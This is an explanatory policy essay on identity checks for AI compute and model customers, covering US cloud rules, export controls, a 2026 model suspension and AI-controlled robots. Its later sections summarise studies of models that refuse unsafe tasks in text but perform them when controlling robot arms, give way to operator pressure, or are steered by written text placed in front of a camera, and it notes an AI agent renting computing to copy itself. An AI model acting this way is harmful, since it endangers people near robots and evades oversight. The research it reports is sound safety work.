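The American effort began on 19 January 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, when he ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers. The order covered infrastructure as a service, which means renting out servers, storage and networks for customers to run their own software on. Foreign hackers were using American servers for theft and espionage and then quickly moving to new ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so police might be unable to identify them.

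The department invited comments in September 2021 and received 21. Cloud companies normally asked new customers for an email address and a payment method, and had no common standard beyond that. Most commenters expected the rules to be costly, and some thought hackers could avoid an identity check anyway.

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks aimed at AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim preferred supervising these rentals to banning them completely, because they expected a ban to cost American companies business while China built its own computing capacity or found it elsewhere. A cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access,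 while a seller can't recall a chip after shipping it.

The scheme would apply only to customers whose computing exceeds a threshold, initially about the amount used to train the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so very few customers would reach the threshold. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into a total number of arithmetic operations without looking at the customer's data. The government would revise the threshold regularly, partly because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing.

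A customer near the threshold would have to provide its incorporation papers, tax number and list of directors. The cloud company would identify the customer's key staff and anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the business or exercised substantial control over it. It would also record roughly what the computing was for and watch for usage that didn't match, such as apparent training by a customer who had said it was only running a finished model. It would report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government. Unclear funding or a request for far more computing than the leading models needed could put a customer in that group.

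Egan and Heim took two warnings from banking. American regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers then began to split their cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a project that needed twice the threshold evenly among three cloud companies, and each would see only two-thirds of the threshold. The companies could catch this by comparing records, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

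The scheme would have done little about the hackers and scammers in the earlier sections, because they used models that someone else had trained. Egan and Heim's proposal largely left out the computing needed to run a finished model. In a footnote, they did note that an AI agent might try to rent computing for itself, for instance to make copies, so they wanted cloud companies to confirm that every customer was a legitimate legal entity.

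### The 2024 proposal

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added two duties to the 2021 plan. Cloud companies would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for hacking. The Commerce Department published a proposed rule covering both orders on 29 January 2024, and the text is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

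Each cloud company would have needed a written customer identification programme. Its first job was to find out whether the customer and all its significant owners were "U.S. persons", a term that includes permanent residents and companies organised under American law. If they all were, the rule stopped there. Otherwise the company had to collect:

- the customer's name, address and significant owners
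- the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to log in or administer the account, with dates and times

Before opening the account, it then had to verify the customer's identity, using documents, other evidence or both, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. The wording closely follows the bank rules, but the duties differ in several ways.

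| | US banks | The 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to verify | All new customers | Foreign customers, and American ones with significant foreign owners |
| Owners to identify | Anyone with 25 percent or more, plus one person who runs the company | Anyone with 25 percent or more, plus anyone with substantial control |
| How long to keep records | Five years after the account closes | At least two years after the account closes or was last used |
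| What to report | Suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days | Foreign customers' training of certain large AI models, within 15 days |

The report on a training run would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and the security protecting the finished model. The proposal left the definition of a reportable model to later technical rules.

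The proposal was unusually strict about resellers. It required an American cloud company to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, and to give the department the reseller's written programme within ten days of a request. If the company knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it had 30 days to end the relationship. The company also had to certify its own programme every year and disclose how many foreign accounts it had not verified. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher.

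This would have gone further on ownership than the steps OpenAI and Anthropic publish today. The Singaporean subsidiary in the earlier example would have had to name the individuals who controlled it, which could have exposed its Chinese parent. The department could also have exempted cloud companies that ran a good enough abuse-detection programme, so some might never have had to collect the documents.

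Even if it had taken effect, the rule would probably not have covered most people who use AI agents. It applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends requests to Claude or ChatGPT is using the provider's software. Commenters had disagreed about whether the rule should extend to finished software sold through the cloud. The rule also did not cover an American with a stolen credit card, as long as the cloud company believed he was American.

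AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised, so no cloud company has had to follow it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training, but the identity checks rested on an order Trump issued in 2021.

### Chips rented from abroad

The Commerce Department can also use export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology to foreign countries or people. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not treated cloud services as exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise companies that ignore this requirement. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

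The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Congressional leaders have since agreed to put three other chip bills into the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* names them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Remote Access Security Act isn't among them, so it will probably have to wait.

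The act would give BIS a power but would not itself require cloud companies to identify anyone. Customer checks would follow in practice, because a company would have to know which customers were foreign before it could apply for licences. A narrower bill introduced in June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

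BIS has partly got around the problem by regulating the chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, companies need a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a data centre can also need a licence when it starts using chips it already has for a customer with headquarters in China. To comply, an operator has to find out where its large customers have their headquarters. This is probably the closest that current US law comes to requiring customer checks on rented AI computing, but it doesn't cover ordinary users of AI models.

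Nvidia has gone further than the law requires. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that the company has said it won't sell chips to customers who rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. To apply that limit, Nvidia has to ask about its customers' customers. AI providers that sell through resellers usually lack this information.

### The June 2026 order

By 2026 the government was more worried about what finished models could do, especially in hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*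 (2026) points out that this gave the decision to an intelligence agency, though a civilian body such as NIST might have been expected to make it.

Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order did not specify how anyone should verify a partner's identity or purpose. It also stated that this part did not authorise a mandatory licence or other permission for releasing an AI model.

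Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

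On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

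Ten days earlier, the president's order had ruled out using its framework to create mandatory licences. The letter was based on export law instead, so it did not formally contradict the order. But an AI company now needed the government's permission to serve most of the world's population.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It had started ID checks two months earlier, but only for a few uses and suspicious accounts. Checking everyone's ID would not have solved the problem. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality, and a foreign passport doesn't settle whether the holder counts as foreign, because export rules normally treat permanent residents as US persons.

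Business customers were even harder to check. If the machine-parts importer had built its ordering tool on Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen requests from a single API key, though a Canadian buyer in the Ohio office, a contractor in Mexico and an agent running overnight could all have been sending them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that such indirect access could count as an export, and advised them to look for tools and agents that called the models automatically. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a provider would have learned whether the importer and its owners were American, but not the nationality of the person using the service.

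### Trusted partners first

On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown notes that the letter granted no exemption for Fable 5. Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This made sense in terms of customer checks, because Anthropic had chosen the organisations that used Mythos and knew who they were, but knew little about most of Fable's users.

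OpenAI similarly delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model first to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, approved of extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

Altman's objection reflects a difference from banking. A bank regulator sets the rules and the bank decides whom to accept, apart from people on published sanctions lists. In June the government was involved in choosing particular companies, and it published no criteria that a rejected company could use to challenge the choice. The government's best counterargument is that it knows things a private company doesn't, such as which infrastructure is most exposed or which applicant is a front for a foreign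 intelligence service. But it could share some of that information with providers without choosing their customers.

On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement completely. In a letter quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and tell it about "any malicious activity".

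The last promise is the closest the episode came to a bank's duty to report suspicions, but it lacks the amounts, deadlines and legal protection that banks have. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025. If a quarter of those involved something malicious, a literal reading of "any malicious activity" would have given it more than 500,000 cases to report. Both sides presumably have something narrower in mind.

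Anthropic's own announcement set out four undertakings:

- It would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

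None of these requires Anthropic to learn more about ordinary customers. The government had objected to foreign users, but Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July without a nationality check. Anthropic had instead trained a new, stricter classifier for all users, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company accepted that it would also block more harmless requests during routine coding.

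Anthropic also disputed that the report justified the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence and no details of the security concern. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. If so, the shutdown denied attackers very little. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with the report could check its findings.

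### Whether Commerce had the power

As legal grounds, the letter cited a statute that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an export risks ending up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown raises three main doubts. BIS had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology. Those opinions were still on its website. Finally, the military intelligence rule names specific countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including Canadians.

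The Remote Access Security Act strengthens the second doubt. The House had voted in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power, though legislators sometimes clarify a power that an agency already has. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

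Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute, among other laws. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers.

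So no court has decided whether BIS can require a licence for using a model over the internet. The department could send another such letter at any time, and a provider that can't separate its foreign users would face the same choice. Providers therefore have a practical reason to collect users' nationality, even though no rule requires it. But collecting it would be a large intrusion on privacy to prepare for an order that may never come.

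### After the letters

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not say what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The June order said the framework should let developers and the government choose trusted partners together, so it may contain vetting criteria that companies hoping to become partners can't yet prepare for.

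At the end of September the White House and six companies signed a separate agreement, which the White House called an accord on "super intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers of oversight: company controls that monitor its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the results. None of the four deals specifically with customers' identities, though an auditor might examine customer checks if a company counted them among its controls.

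### Bills, state laws, Europe and China

Congress is considering three major proposals on advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None has become law. All three would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The bills mainly regulate models and the companies that build them, and none makes customer identification a main provision.

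Kasanmascheff describes the revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, published on 19 November, as a federal minimum for safeguards that would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective. Other accounts say that it sets no binding federal standards. A future regulator could decide that customer vetting is a necessary safeguard for some models, but the bills don't require it.

State laws take a similar approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law will add annual outside audits from 2028. A developer can comply with all three without identifying its customers. However, California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. If that framework says only vetted customers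 will get a dangerous capability, the state can enforce what was a voluntary check. The risk of a fine also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

The EU's AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to identify their customers either. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of how to reduce risk. A provider could choose other measures, such as filtering requests. If European regulators decided that filtering was not enough for a particular model, vetting would be an obvious next requirement.

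Since January 2023, China has required providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images, sound and video, to verify users' real identities. Providers can use a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service, and must not let unverified users publish material through the service. Separate rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers that find users breaking the law to warn them, restrict or end their service, keep records and report them.

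A phone number is a much stronger check in China than it is at OpenAI, because Chinese phone companies have to register customers under their real names. Once a user enters a six-digit code from a text message, the provider has a number that the police can later trace to a person. The Chinese rules show that large AI services can operate while identifying almost all their users. But the rules are largely meant to control what people publish, and they let the government trace dissidents as well as hackers. They also offer little guidance on whether a particular business should have access to a dangerous capability, which is the harder decision for a provider.

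### Cato's case against a mandate

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in November 2026 that governments should be very sceptical of broad customer-check mandates for AI. It divides the argument for them into eight premises, accepts the first, that companies and their customers are generally free to decide what records to keep, and disputes the other seven.

The second premise is that some transactions carry a higher risk of crime. Cato doubts that regulators could separate risky security work from routine work, since "cyber-related activity" might include testing a network, researching flaws or installing patches. A provider afraid of penalties would flag all of it, and some entrepreneurs would avoid security work. This is a good argument against a rule based on the subject of a request. A rule could instead apply to access to particular models, such as GPT-6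 Cyber or Mythos, for which providers already approve every customer. Someone would have to update the list of models as ordinary ones improve.

Cato also denies that the alternatives are inadequate. It wants governments to first try increasing penalties, giving investigators more money and helping companies improve their security. The June order already told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But Cato says in the same article that a US subpoena has little force in some foreign jurisdictions, which also limits how far higher penalties would deter hackers who live there. Better security is the strongest of its alternatives because it works no matter who the attacker is, but it is slow, and many of the small organisations that need it most can't afford it.

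The fourth premise is that knowing more about customers leads to timely enforcement. Cato says that in one year, banking rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 IRS investigations. That count leaves out the work of other agencies, and most federal investigators in a Government Accountability Office survey had used banks' suspicious activity reports. Most of the 28 million reports seem to be automatic ones on cash transactions above $10,000, since banks file only about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports a year. An AI scheme could leave out automatic reports, but it would still produce false alarms because offenders are rare.

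Cato also argues that nobody can precisely detect the dangerous customers. In its example, a tester working for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware gang type the same request to map the hospital's network. The provider can't tell them apart by the request, and if it asks why they want the map, the criminal will lie. But a provider can ask for evidence as well as an explanation, as Anthropic already does with Red Team applicants.

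Cato responds that criminals will split their work among accounts and providers, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports already describe people using multiple accounts and providers this way. Cato concludes that a mandate would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". That seems about right for well-funded groups but too strong for beginners, who often make mistakes and would struggle to produce credentials.

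The sixth premise is that the scheme won't collect unnecessary information or misuse what it collects. Customers' descriptions of their security work could reveal their products or weaknesses, and Cato warns that logs from thousands of customers would give a thief a list of targets. Cato says this list would exist only because the law required it, but Anthropic's 30-day retention rule already produces such logs, so the risk largely exists without a law. A law could reduce the risk by limiting how long providers keep records and who can read them. The 2024 cloud proposal required access controls, but it set a minimum period for keeping records and no maximum.

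Cato's related worry about researchers and journalists is harder to answer. If they know a provider may show the government their questions about hacking, some will stop asking or switch to models that no American company can monitor. Limiting checks to the most dangerous capabilities would reduce the problem, but the people who most need those capabilities for defence would still have to accept monitoring.

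Cato also doubts that detection would lead to enforcement, because many offenders are abroad and the agencies are short of staff. These problems matter less for AI providers than for the police, because a provider can close an account within minutes, without a subpoena or an arrest. But the customer may return within days under another name, as the chikungunya platform did, so the ban has to be easy for the provider to repeat and hard for the customer to evade.

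The last premise is that enforcement would serve the public. Cato expects agencies to pursue startups, which are easier targets than foreign criminals and find compliance more expensive than large companies do. Small providers might disappear, leaving the big ones with fewer competitors. Egan and Heim's threshold partly addresses this by putting the cost on companies that could afford it, but exempting small providers gives criminals a reason to use them. Cato also fears that a mandate would gradually turn AI companies into agents of the state, as the banking statute allows the Treasury to do with financial institutions. The events of June partly support that fear, since the government cut off a legal software company for more than two weeks over a report about someone else's use of the model.

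Cato makes an exception for early access. When a provider gives its most capable system to a few partners, Cato thinks it is sensible to know exactly who they are. Project Glasswing began this way. If as many defenders come to need such tools as Anthropic expects, the exception would start to look like the broad scheme Cato opposes.

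## What changes when an AI customer controls robots

The agents in the cases so far acted on computers. The same models can also control machines, where a mistake can cause a collision, not just a wrong answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model acquires when connected to motors and sensors. They argue that developers' usual tests and safeguards don't suit the resulting risks, which several companies in the supply chain would have to manage together.

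### Robots in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). More than 16,000 of those shipped in the third quarter, about as many as Counterpoint counted for all of 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*).

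Other counts differ. Counterpoint counted 22,000 for the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from another research firm and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese makers. According to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), the market researcher IDC counted about 25,000 and found that Chinese companies had made over 95 percent of them. IDC also reports that the average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600.

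Most of these robots do not work in factories. Manufacturing received 13 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and logistics 5 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Third-quarter growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public transport, while factories and warehouses were mostly still running pilots.

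Driverless cars are fewer but do far more work. Waymo has roughly 4,000 of them and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Its cars gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The Texas register listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo cars on 11 November, though registered cars are not necessarily in service (Tesla Mag, *Robotaxi au Texas*, 2026). Passengers choose a destination but cannot tell the car how to drive, so vetting them would do little for safety.

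Humanoids and driverless cars are a small part of the robots in use. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, puts the total at "millions", including drones and household and business machines.

General-purpose models have become surprisingly good at controlling robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested a model that OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. Given recorded demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps, the model scored 81.9 percent on a simulated test of two-armed and other tabletop work, and 87.3 percent on one for robot hands. On eight real robot set-ups, including a humanoid, it was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

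On real robots, the model could not keep retrying because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time. It often failed to detect whether an action had worked, and it could not reliably recover from mistakes with lasting consequences. In a prototype test where the simulated world kept moving while the model computed its next action, its view of the scene could be out of date by the time it acted. Even simple tasks were too slow and expensive for commercial use.

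Driverless cars also make dangerous mistakes, despite far more practice. According to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after three cars entered a construction zone and, the next day, another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused commercial freeway rides in every market.

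### From an instruction to a moving arm

Suppose the machine-parts importer buys a humanoid for its warehouse, and a worker asks it to move a box of bearings to the shelf by the door. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes an arrangement in which two models share this kind of job. A reasoning model turns the worker's request and the camera images into a plan to walk to the box, lift it, carry it and put it down. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns each step into motor commands. Underneath both, a fast controller keeps the robot balanced and stops it from hitting things.

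The reasoning model can run in the cloud, where the provider receives the instruction and the images and can refuse the request or close the account partway through the task. The balance controller has to run on the robot, because a robot that is falling over can't wait for a reply from a data centre. The vision-language-action (VLA) model can run in either place. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a version that runs on the robot, for machines that have to work without an internet connection. When the VLA runs on the robot, the provider doesn't receive its instructions and so can't refuse them.

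The on-device model is also poorly suited to refusing tasks by itself, because it takes in text and images but outputs only movements, as numbers. Its model card recommends pairing it with a reasoning model that can judge whether a task is safe, and with controllers that limit force and avoid collisions. *HazardArena* (2026) notes that developers train vision-language-action models mainly to predict actions or imitate recorded movements, and that it is unclear whether such a model would avoid a dangerous movement it is able to make.

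Any developer can use Google's reasoning model, but only early-access partners get its VLAs, according to Google DeepMind (2026). This limits who gets Google's best motor control, but people can still control robots without it. In several of the tests described below, models that anyone can buy directed the robot's gripper without a VLA.

A provider cannot easily tell when an AI customer is controlling a real robot. Researchers who test models on robots often use the same set of commands for a simulated robot and a real one. Camera images may reveal whether the robot is real, but a customer that sends only text could be running a video game, a laboratory simulation or a machine next to a person.

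### Four routes to harm

A robot can hurt someone because of the customer, an intruder, the model or a change to the machine. Customer checks affect some of these risks much more than others.

| Route | Who wants the harm | What customer checks could do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | The account holder | Make access harder to get or regain, and leave a name for the police |
| Hijacked robot | An outsider | Very little, since the requests come from an honest customer's account |
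| Misbehaving model | Nobody | Establish whether the customer can supervise the robot, but not prevent the error |
| Stolen or altered machine | A thief, or an owner who has removed its limits | Cut off a model in the cloud once someone reports the problem, but not one on board |

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists a broader set of risks: malicious and accidental physical harm, informational risks such as surveillance in the home, economic risks such as job losses, and social risks such as discrimination and unclear liability. Customer checks apply mainly to malicious physical harm, and to spying by people who rent or buy robots for that purpose. They don't protect warehouse workers from losing their jobs to a verified company's safe robots.

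### Customers who mean harm

Vermeer and colleagues tabulate what three kinds of attacker might do with robots and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) at four levels of harm. An individual could stalk or extort people, commit sporadic assaults or, at worst, cause one mass-casualty event. An organised group could cause several such events, and a state could go as far as general warfare. The table gives no probabilities. Most of the scenarios also involve hijacked robots, whereas a malicious customer only has to buy or rent a robot and instruct it.

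The model may refuse that instruction. Perlo and colleagues review earlier research showing that robots controlled by language models inherit the models' weakness to jailbreaks, so an attacker could, for example, make a robot deliberately cause a collision. Those attacks took some skill, but newer tests suggest that a customer often doesn't need any.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five unsafe tasks. One was to stab a doll lying next to a loaf of bread. The others sounded ordinary but were dangerous, such as putting a can, which held compressed air, on a lit burner. When a user asked for written instructions and named the objects, the models refused 73 percent of the time. When the models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused only 18 to 25 percent of the time, depending on how they gave it commands.

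The researchers repeated the test with six of the models on a physical robot, in 864 trials. The models refused 18 percent of the time when they set the position of the gripper and 41 percent when they set the angles of the joints. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every written request, refused none of its trials on the physical robot.

This is partly because the models failed to recognise objects. Two of them mistook the doll for a bag. But recognition wasn't the whole problem, because the models behaved differently in text and in simulation even when the researchers gave them a list of the objects. In text, they refused the tasks with the burner, a toaster and a battery pack between 73 and 97 percent of the time. With control of the simulated arms, they never refused these tasks. In the 174 real trials where a model went along with the burner task, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or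 fire, although the same models had warned about these in text.

These results are weaker evidence about malicious customers than the headline figures suggest. Four of the five tasks would cause accidents, but an honest person could ask for them, and the fifth, stabbing a doll, injures nobody. Both Claude models in the study agreed in text to stab the doll every time a user asked. Each task had only one wording, and a language model labelled the simulated results. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that four of six models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, but it borrowed the scenes from Sun and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence. The researchers hardly tried to trick the models, though, and a determined customer would try harder. A provider that connects its model to robots can't count on refusals to stop that customer, so it has more reason to know who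 the customer is.

### Robots that someone else takes over

In 2026 the security firm IOActive and a partner, Alias Robotics, used an AI agent to examine a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton that assists the wearer's legs. For each, the agent started with only the product's name and access to it. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. None of the three robots properly checked who was giving it commands. From one lawnmower, the agent found 267 others connected to the manufacturer's server and confirmed that it could command any of them.

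IOActive had found the same kinds of flaw in 2017. It says the need for special knowledge no longer protects robots, because AI tools supply that knowledge. The exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. IOActive and Alias both sell robot security, and three products are a small sample, but the lawnmower result doesn't depend on sample size.

Unitree, a Chinese company, made about a quarter of the humanoids shipped in the third quarter. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, also from a security vendor, summarises research which found that someone within radio range could take full control of several Unitree models, and that the attack could spread wirelessly to other robots nearby. Researchers also found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the owner.

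Customer checks do almost nothing to prevent hijacking. All 267 lawnmower owners could have passed them by showing a passport and describing their lawns honestly. If a hijacked robot uses a cloud model, the provider sees requests from a customer it has already approved. Checks might help earlier, if the attacker needs a restricted model to find the flaw, but IOActive's agent is open source and the flaws it found were basic.

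Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an attacker. The worst case they imagine is an attack by robots, driverless vehicles and drones on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work. The lawnmowers show that one intrusion can reach many machines of the same make. An attack on the scale RAND imagines would need a weakness common to many makes, or a malicious update from a large manufacturer. The malicious update is easier to picture because a few companies make most humanoids. Unitree and AGIBOT together made 55 percent of those shipped in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti.

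An attacker may not have to break in. Recorded Future describes tests in which researchers steered driving and drone software by placing written words in view of the camera. This works like the hidden text on a supplier's web page, and checking the customer can't prevent it because the person who puts up the sign may be a stranger. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and describes attacks at every level, from sensors and planning to an agent's memory.

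The owner can also alter the machine. Anthropic's policy for physical equipment relies on a controller, independent of Claude, that enforces limits such as a maximum speed. IOActive found that anyone could easily replace the built-in software of two of the three robots it examined. An owner who did that to a delivery robot could remove its 6 km/h limit, and the requests reaching Anthropic would look the same as before. A thief could do the same, and although the owner can cancel a stolen robot's access to a cloud model, the robot would still have whatever runs on board.

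### Honest customers and unsafe robots

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested instructions that a well-meaning customer might give. Each of the eleven tasks paired a harmless request with a danger in the scene. In one, a family member asked the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free surface was a child's toy box. Alt gave the same tasks to six models in six settings, from a question in a chat window to control of a simulated robot arm. Every setting gave the models enough information to spot the danger.

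The models took or recommended the dangerous action in 14 percent of cases in chat and carried it out in 47 percent when they controlled the robot arm. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 percent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. The closed models showed no measurable change. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent in every setting, and OpenAI's two models never went above 10 percent.

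In 73 percent of the unsafe cases, the model had flagged the danger before going ahead. Models that refused at first gave way to pressure about twice as often when they were controlling a robot. A scripted operator applied the pressure by offering reassurance, claiming to be in charge and complaining about the delay, without giving any new information. This matters for customer checks because a robot takes instructions from people in the room. The provider may have verified the importer, and even the worker who set up the robot, but a visitor who sounds confident could still persuade it to do something unsafe.

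Sun and colleagues found that every model refused less once it controlled a robot, including two closed models that Alt also tested and found fairly safe. Sun and colleagues counted refusals, so a dangerous attempt counted against a model even if it failed, while Alt counted only dangerous actions that happened in the simulator. Alt's tasks also supplied clues such as labels and laboratory records, and came after one or two ordinary tasks. These differences may account for much of the gap between the results, but nobody has tested this by running both sets of tasks on the same robot.

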